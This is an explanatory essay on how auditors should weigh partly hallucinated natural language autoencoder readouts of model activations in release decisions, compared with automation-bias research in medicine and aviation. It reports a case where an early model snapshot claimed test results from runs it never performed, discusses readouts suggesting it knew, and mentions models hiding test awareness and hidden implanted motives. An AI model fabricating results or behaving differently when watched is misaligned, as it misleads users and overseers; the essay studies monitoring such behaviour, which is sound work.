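# How auditors should weigh partly hallucinated interpretability outputs in high-stakes decisions

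## The readouts, their errors and the decision they feed

A large language model turns text into numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability studies the numbers in the middle. Most of its tools produce scores, graphs or lists of concepts that only specialists can interpret. Newer tools produce English sentences, which auditors now read when they examine a model before its release. Many of these sentences are informative, and many, including some of the informative ones, contain false details.

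The target model is the language model under examination. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, typically thousands of them, called an activation. An activation encodes some of what the model has computed about the text so far, but nobody can read it by eye. A readout is the text that a tool produces from one of the target model's activations. A verbalizer is another language model trained to turn activations into readouts.

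An auditor examines the target model for dangerous or dishonest behaviour before the public can use it. Some auditors work for the developer and others are outside evaluators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its model Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the company's staff ran most of the tests and that outside evaluators contributed findings that fed into the launch decision. The release decision is whether to release a model, hold it for investigation, or release it with restrictions. Restrictions can limit who gets access. The public received Claude Fable 5.1, a version with extra safeguards, while only vetted users received direct access to Mythos 5.1.

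A capable model may recognise a test and behave accordingly without mentioning it, so auditors who look only at what it writes and does can be misled. Activations offer evidence that does not depend on what the model discloses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a tool for producing readouts of activations, describes an exercise in which AI agents acted as auditors and tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Agents with readouts succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that had implanted the motive. Agents without readouts succeeded in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. The readouts clearly helped, but agents using them still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

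### How a natural language autoencoder works

That exercise used a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In an NLA, the code is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts from three copies of one language model.

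One copy stays frozen and serves as the target model. The researchers run text through it and take the activation *h* for one token at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model. A second copy becomes the verbalizer. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, and the researchers insert a rescaled *h* where the numerical code for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a text *z* of four or five short snippets. The third copy, cut off after the layer that *h* came from, becomes the reconstructor. It receives *z* but not *h*, and outputs an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*(*z*).

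Training pushes the estimate towards the original. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The average runs over many activations and over the texts that the verbalizer writes for them. Because a raw squared distance means little by itself, researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error of a lazy guesser who ignores the text and always answers with the mean activation *h̄*:

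$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

A score of 0 means no improvement over the baseline guess, and 1 means perfect recovery. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the baseline's error remained.

The reconstructor learns by regression, which adjusts its weights after each batch of examples to bring its output closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several texts for the same activation, and the texts that bring the reconstructor's output closest to *h* earn the most reward and become more likely.

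Starting from raw copies does not work well, because a model that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and write down what a language model must be thinking about where each snippet breaks off. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned at the start, so the readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty. Some of the tendency to describe activations as a train of thought may come from there too. The researchers concede that the procedure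 introduces biases they have not studied closely.

### Why a false sentence can score well

The training objective requires only that the reconstructor recover *h* from the text. The loss has no term for whether the text is true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the text does not even have to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an invented example to show that a description can be good enough to find an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a readout states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the part about softening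 bad news doesn't lower the score. Replacing that part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only by however far the new words shift the reconstructed vector.

Real readouts also get plain facts wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a model a text stating that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout correctly identified the subject as a person's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Such a false or unsupported claim is a confabulation, which many researchers call a hallucination. Lek and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the assertions from four publicly released NLAs were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

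The training reward favours true claims on average, which is a fair objection to the claim that training ignores truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from readouts, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Yet longer training did not reduce confabulation. The rate stayed roughly flat in their runs, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the recipe on three open models, it rose as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld offer a plausible explanation, which is that the reward may track closeness to the subject, and true claims are the closest on average. This would fit the deletion test, where false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims did.

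*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a more direct test, which used the reconstructor of one released NLA to score competing descriptions against the true activation. The right description beat descriptions taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent rival that differed in one false claim, it won 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The experiment is small, and it treated the verbalizer's own text as the true description, although such texts also contain false claims. Still, we would expect this result from the loss, because training compares each text with a single target and never with a rival text.

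Readouts with these errors can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave the readouts from those same four NLAs to a separate model that could not see the original text. It answered questions about features of the text such as topic, sentiment and tense with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, was usually better at naming the native language of an essay's writer from readouts of its own activations than from the essay. So a reader can learn something from a readout that the model would not have reported, even when most of the readout's details are wrong. Knowing that most of its claims are false is not enough reason for an auditor to discard it.

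### Activation oracles, probes and sparse autoencoders

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a question about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one or more activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, followed by a question in plain English, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. The oracles generalized to quite different questions, including requests for a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, but they often guessed wrong and were not trained to express doubt.

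A linear probe is much simpler. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations labeled for one property, and it returns only a score for that property. It has little capacity to hallucinate, but someone has to think of each property first and train a new probe for it.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary. The components have no names, so a person or a model labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A label can mislead if it describes something that only appears alongside what the component represents.

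NLAs need no question or dictionary, so they are convenient at the start of an investigation, when the auditor has only vague suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give unprompted readouts more weight than an oracle's answers, because a question such as whether the user is Russian suggests a plausible answer to the oracle. But NLAs and oracles are both complete language models and can make inferences of their own. Anthropic's account of activation oracles gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and report it as the model's belief.

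### A readout from the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it gave an AI investigator an NLA and transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot of the model. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Another step grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

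In one coding conversation, the model had no tools for running code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two candidate strategies, and wrote in its testing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had run neither. Readouts from those tokens contained the phrases "never actually ran it in the session", "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic's caption describes the snapshot as aware that it had run no simulation and was therefore presenting false results.

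There are two claims here. The first, that no simulation took place, is a checkable claim, meaning one that the text the model was processing can confirm or refute. The transcript confirms it, because nothing in the session could have run the code. The second, that the model knew this as it wrote, is a claim about cognition, meaning one about what the model believes, intends or notices, which the text cannot settle. The phrase "never actually ran it" makes only the checkable claim. "Inventing" and "fabricated" also suggest that the model knew, and a reader who has just confirmed that no simulation took place may easily accept this second claim without separate evidence.

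The confirmed part of the readout adds almost nothing to the audit, because a careful reader of the transcript could have established that the results were made up. It only helps a hurried reader know where to look. Denamganaï makes the general point that a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on questions the transcript leaves open. Any special value this readout has therefore lies in its claim about cognition, which nobody can look up.

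The model may well have known that the results were invented, but the same phrases could have appeared even if it hadn't. If the activations encoded that this was a chat, that no tool had run, and that the passage reported test results, a verbalizer could infer that the results were invented even if the target model had never made that inference, just as an oracle might work out that the user is Irish. Or the target model may have represented the passage as made-up text, much as it would a line of fiction, without that representation affecting its decision to write it. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about readouts suggesting that a model believes it is being tested, because a state that encoded only how artificial the prompt looked would respond to the researchers' checks in the same way.

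The three phrases with the same meaning are not independent evidence, because they came from one verbalizer reading one passage and the same error could have produced all three. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but they measured this for claims about the input text and state that their results do not cover claims about cognition. Their advice to read for themes instead of details does not help much either, because the theme here, fabrication, is correct whether or not the model knew.

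Bazzani and Mossing ran the closest thing to a controlled version of the example. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. A judge then looked for phrases in the readouts suggesting that the model knew the result was made up. Scores varied so much between training runs of the same NLA that they decided not to use the test to compare versions of the NLA. The test also has no way, apart from the readouts, of telling whether Qwen knew.

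The difference matters a lot for a release decision. If a model reports tests it never ran because it lost track of what it did, it is unreliable, and more checking of its work may contain the problem. A model that knows it ran no tests and reports results anyway is dishonest, which makes its other reports suspect, including those to auditors. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns in this part of the assessment indicated a significant misalignment concern. That may be right even if the claim about cognition is true, because the activations came from an early snapshot, not the released model.

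An auditor can rely on such a readout too much or too little. Over-reliance, which researchers usually call automation bias, means following an aid when it is wrong. An auditor might record that the model knowingly lied when the word "knowingly" came only from the verbalizer, and perhaps hold a release because of it. An auditor might also take the absence of an incriminating readout as clearing the model, which Šekrst and Geld fear regulators in particular will do. Under-reliance means ignoring an aid when it is right. An auditor who has seen the tool invent names and quotations might dismiss the phrase about inventing a narrative, and so approve a model that does know when it is making up results.

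When a release depends on a readout that says a model is "inventing a narrative", the weight auditors give it should depend largely on how much more often the verbalizer writes that phrase when the model knows it is fabricating than when the model is merely mistaken. Neither the readout's fluency nor its accuracy about the transcript can determine that weight.

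## How clinicians misjudge imperfect decision support

Natural language autoencoders date from 2026, so there is little record yet of how auditors misjudge them. Clinicians have used imperfect aids for decades, including computer marks on mammograms and pop-up warnings about prescriptions, and more recently advice from language models. A biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows whether the clinician or the aid was right, so researchers can count how often clinicians relied on the aid too much or too little.

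Counting them takes some care, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, dealt with this by recording every answer twice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw the answer of a language-model system, with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own. The system's mistakes arose naturally. With both answers on record, each error has a rate that covers only the cases in which the advice could have changed the result:

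$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct answers given up after wrong advice}}{\text{correct answers that met wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers kept despite right advice}}{\text{wrong answers that met right advice}}$$

In a single session, the same physicians both gave up 17 of 48 correct answers (35%) when the system was wrong and failed to adopt its right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%) when they were wrong themselves. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, largely because they received right advice after a wrong answer more than three times as often as wrong advice after a right one. Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for claims about cognition, so an auditor can't assume that the balance will be as favourable.

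### Following an aid when it is wrong

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed 74 studies of people working with automated advice, mostly in healthcare and aviation. Most found that the aids improved performance overall, but over-reliance appeared in many fields. The journal version, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), pooled four healthcare studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). That estimate rests on few studies, and because it is a relative increase, the absolute harm depends on how often clinicians err without help.

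Some studies in the review found no over-reliance. In one, the computer's false marks on medical images mostly fell in different places from those that human readers wrongly suspected, so the readers could easily dismiss them. If that explanation is right, the dangerous errors are the ones an expert might have made anyway. An auditor can easily dismiss an invented surname in a readout, but may accept a mistaken claim that a model "knew" its results were false if they already suspect it.

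The best-known experiment produced much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade supposedly produced by an AI system. The first ten of these grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct grade.

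| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice. The radiologists never graded the images without advice, so some of each group's gap reflects the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, so the results describe how radiologists respond to purported AI advice and do not carry over directly to clinical practice.

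In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. The software put at least one false mark on half the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked places as certainly normal without the software, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. With only three readers at each experience level, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, but it conflicts with the losses that Dratsch and colleagues found among their experts.

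The kind of error may be one reason, since an expert can inspect and dismiss a false mark on a particular blood vessel but has nothing to inspect when an aid wrongly gives no warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the radiologists looked less at the images, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. An auditor who finds nothing incriminating in the readouts may similarly read the transcript less closely.

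Harm looks much rarer when the aid is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without a model whose errors arose naturally. Adopting a wrong output caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so harm occurred in about 10% of the cases where it could have. The 10% figure is the relevant one for auditors, who meet wrong output far more often than those pathologists did because most claims in readouts are unsupported.

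Experts can also do better than the bad advice they receive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical-care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An existing AI system, not a language model, recommended a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a treatment that an expert panel considered optimal in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the system, the figure would have been 31.8%. The figure for unaided physicians was 47.1%, which was not significantly different from the aided result.

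Physicians who were shown a recommendation chose that exact plan 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so they were not simply recognising bad recommendations. But they chose plans one step away from the recommended one, such as a slightly different dose, more often when the advice was poor than when it was good. An auditor can make a similar adjustment by keeping the checkable part of a readout and setting the rest aside until other evidence supports it.

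### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives its advice in fluent sentences, as a verbalizer does, rather than as a single number like a suggested grade. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive unmodified ChatGPT-4o recommendations and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations.

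Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were unaltered and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model. Because the trial had no group without AI, we can't tell how far wrong advice pushed physicians below their unaided level. Physicians did worse with altered advice despite 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse still.

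Apparent evidence makes wrong advice harder to resist. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether the sources that the system cited supported its answer. When physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one source supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23 (35%). The difference is very large, but the numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Physicians who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of a citation's effect. A vignette experiment that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises suggests that visual explanations do not remove the problem.

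An auditor reading the Mythos 5.1 readout is in a similar position, because the confirmed part can seem to support the rest. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could have checked the cited source and found that it did not answer the question, but an auditor cannot check what the model knew by reading the transcript.

### Readers whom an aid helps or hinders

Averages can hide large effects in both directions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms twice, with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The original researchers had found no significant effect of the software. But for any reader and any cancer,

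$$P(\text{found with aid}) - P(\text{found without aid}) = P(\text{aided}) - P(\text{hindered})$$

where "aided" means that the reader finds the cancer only with the software, and "hindered" that the reader finds it only without. A difference of zero can mean that readers ignored the software, or that it helped and harmed them equally often.

Povyakalo and colleagues measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's skill as the proportion of cancers the reader correctly recalled for further tests, minus the proportion of healthy patients wrongly recalled. The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the six most skilled readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40%, so they lost more than a third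 of their detections.

The second result calls for caution because it rests on six readers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay. Readers picked for a high score without the software would also tend to score a little lower the next time, whatever they used. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much because skill and the share of cancers found were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak reassurance. In two follow-up studies that used many cancers the software had marked wrongly, radiologists found significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it, which makes the result more believable.

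The software also did worse on the cancers that readers found difficult, correctly marking 27% of them compared with 82% of the easier ones. An aid like this is therefore less helpful in the cases where a doubtful reader would most want a second opinion. In those cases, the absence of a mark is poor evidence that no cancer is present.

### Ignoring an aid when it is right

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings in the studies it reviewed. An override is an error only if the warning was right for that patient. High override rates alone therefore don't prove alert fatigue, the tendency to stop attending to warnings after too many of them, though people often cite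 them as proof.

*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors had overridden about 53% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, but that share varied widely by type of alert. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function, so the two types would look equally useless from override rates alone. Yet 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides.

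Auditors need the same breakdown for readouts, with a separate error rate for each kind of claim rather than a general impression of the tool. Claims about cognition could be wrong more or less often than names and quotations.

The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, shows how a poor aid can make under-reliance almost reasonable. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis developed in 7% of the stays. At the threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays. It caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were for patients without sepsis.

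These figures describe the alerts clinicians would see, but they are not direct evidence of under-reliance because they don't measure how clinicians responded. The alert appeared in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2, so an alert raises the chance of sepsis from 7% to about 12%. A clinician who ignored every alert would be right most of the time but would also ignore alerts for 843 real cases. The alert added little in many of these cases, however, since Wong and colleagues counted only 183 patients with sepsis whom the model identified and whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

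Physicians can also gain little from an aid that performs well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. Under-reliance probably explains some of this gap, but physicians may also have written worse prompts than the researchers, who wrote the prompts when they tested the model alone. The trial can't distinguish advice that physicians rejected from advice that they never obtained.

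A general dislike of machines does not seem to be why clinicians misjudge imperfect decision support. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist.

### Counting the same evidence twice

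All these studies test whether experts follow an aid. A radiology experiment measured how much weight they give it, which is closer to the auditor's problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Radiologists gave a probability for each possible disease instead of a yes or no, and some assessed the same patients with and without the AI. The researchers could therefore compare how far a prediction moved the radiologists with how far it should have moved them.

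The comparison uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Let *D* be the disease, *h* what the radiologist learns from the image, and *s* the AI's prediction. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log \frac{P(D \mid h,s)}{P(\text{not } D \mid h,s)} = b\,\log \frac{P(D \mid h)}{P(\text{not } D \mid h)} + a\,\log \frac{P(s \mid D,h)}{P(s \mid \text{not } D,h)}$$

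The left side comes from the radiologist's assessment with the AI, and the first term on the right from the assessment without it. The last term is the strength of the new evidence, and the researchers estimated it from the cases. A radiologist who combines everything correctly has *a* = *b* = 1. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with their own reading.

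Agarwal and colleagues found that mistake and another, which concerns the *h* in the last term. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so the same shadow can mislead both, and a prediction that agrees with the radiologist partly repeats what the radiologist already saw. The correct calculation therefore uses how often the AI would make this prediction in patients whose images already look this way to the radiologist. The radiologists' answers fitted a version without *h* better, meaning that they treated the prediction as if it came from an independent source.

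A radiologist who treats an AI's flag as independent of their own reading can make too much of agreement and too little of disagreement. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that a suspicious-looking image raises the radiologist's estimate to 75%. The AI flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones overall, but among patients with suspicious-looking images it flags 95% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. If the AI flags a patient with a suspicious-looking image, a radiologist who assumes independence multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by 4 and arrives at 92%. The flag should multiply the odds by only about 1.6, which gives 83%. If the AI does not flag the patient, the same radiologist drops to 43%, when the right answer is 27%.

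The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. They improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Because the two mistakes can have opposite effects, telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would not correct both. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training could remove the mistakes, giving a case to either the radiologist or the AI would usually be better than having one assist the other. The Swedish MASAI screening trial also used AI to allocate work, by deciding how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

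Combining people and AI gives disappointing results outside radiology too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but somewhat worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

Auditors are also likely to count evidence twice. They have usually read the transcript that the activations came from. If it contains test results that nobody could have obtained, they suspect fabrication, and the readout may mention fabrication for the same reason. The agreement seems like independent confirmation, although much of it comes from the same transcript.

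### What predicts each error

Experience protects clinicians against only some mistakes. It reduced over-reliance in the mammography experiment and seemed to remove it in the aneurysm study, but in Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis the most skilled readers suffered the greatest harm. These findings may conflict partly because skill is not the same as years of practice. The evidence is also consistent with experts being good at rejecting false marks but bad at noticing when an aid has missed something. Familiarity with the aid may counteract professional experience. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites evidence that such familiarity can lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate output.

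The evidence on confidence is also mixed. PSQH reports that reliance on technology falls as people become more confident in their own decisions. But most of the places where the aneurysm software raised radiologists' suspicions were ones they had confidently rated as normal without it. Two of the nine radiologists also told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. An auditor who must later explain why they disregarded the words "fabricated-but-plausible" could feel similar pressure.

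Workload can contribute to both errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch an aid's mistakes when they are multitasking at the end of a shift with a system that has generally been reliable. Under-reliance may depend more on the number of alerts than on the amount of work. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues found that primary care clinicians accepted fewer reminders as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones, but found no effect of workload. An NLA can produce a readout for every token, and neighbouring tokens often yield nearly the same text, so auditors could face a lot of repetition.

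A high false-alarm rate encourages people to ignore an aid, and a long run of correct output encourages them to stop checking it. Readouts can have both effects, because their themes are often right while their details are often wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. If this holds for auditors, they will defer most on claims about cognition, which are the hardest to verify.

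Feedback does not reliably solve the problem. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Although the physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, they treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

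Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. Asking auditors how much they trust a verbalizer may therefore reveal little about how they use it. The labels also influenced which evidence the physicians collected, because they saw the drug's effects only in patients they chose to treat. Auditors who open only the transcripts a readout flags will have the same problem, since they will rarely see the cases the tool missed.

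## How pilots and air traffic controllers misjudge imperfect automation

In a flight simulator, researchers decide whether an engine is on fire and when the automated aid will be wrong about it, so they already know the correct answer. This lets them separate two errors that a single rate of over-reliance combines. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka defines an error of commission as following an automated warning or instruction without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it.

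An auditor using the Mythos 5.1 readouts would make an error of commission by wrongly recording that the model lied deliberately, and an error of omission by wrongly clearing it because no readout looked suspicious. A remedy for one error may not reduce the other. When Skitka's group taught students about both, the students made fewer errors of commission but no fewer errors of omission.

### A false engine fire

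*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five indicators besides the automated alert would show an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false engine fire alert.

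Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine with no sign of fire beyond the alert. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer in that situation to leave the engine running.

Some of them may not have realised this. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes a "phantom memory" among pilots in these simulations. To justify the shutdown, they cited several indicators that they remembered as confirming the fire, but those indicators had not been present. A pilot with such a memory believes that he followed the rule, so asking him whether he checked would not reveal that he hadn't.

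The automation seems to have contributed to the shutdowns, beyond ordinary caution. A pilot might reasonably shut down an engine first and investigate later, because an airliner can fly with one engine out and a real fire can destroy the aircraft. But the pilots themselves judged a shutdown on the alert alone to be the less safe choice, and caution doesn't explain the false memories. Aviation Today also cites a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

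People can follow a false alert because they never look at the other instruments, dismiss what they see there, or look without taking it in. The phantom memories fit the third explanation best, although a pilot who never looked could also fill the gap in memory with the signs that usually accompany a fire. Mosier suggests that experience makes this worse, since experienced pilots have firmer expectations of what should be there.

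A readout with the right theme and the wrong details seems well suited to producing such memories. An auditor who reads "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary" and confirms that the results were made up might later recall that the model had also hesitated or changed its story when questioned, because liars often do, even if the readout mentioned neither. An audit report should therefore quote the transcript passage that supports each claim, and the auditor should copy that passage from the transcript rather than rely on memory.

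Mosier also blames the way cockpit displays look. They reduce complicated data to simple pictures, which encourage a quick overall impression when pilots need to compare values step by step. A verbalizer similarly turns thousands of numbers into a few English phrases. In another experiment Mosier describes, pilots who met contradictory indications rightly took longer and checked more, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed the problem less accurately. Auditors facing a launch deadline could easily do the same.

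### The same events with and without an aid

The engine-fire experiment had no comparison group that flew without the alert. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) included an unaided group, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the results. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched for 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or their aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always correct.

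The aid gave the right prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a false instruction for another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for the false-instruction events is the total minus the figures for the other two groups.

| Aid's behaviour | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
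| False instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
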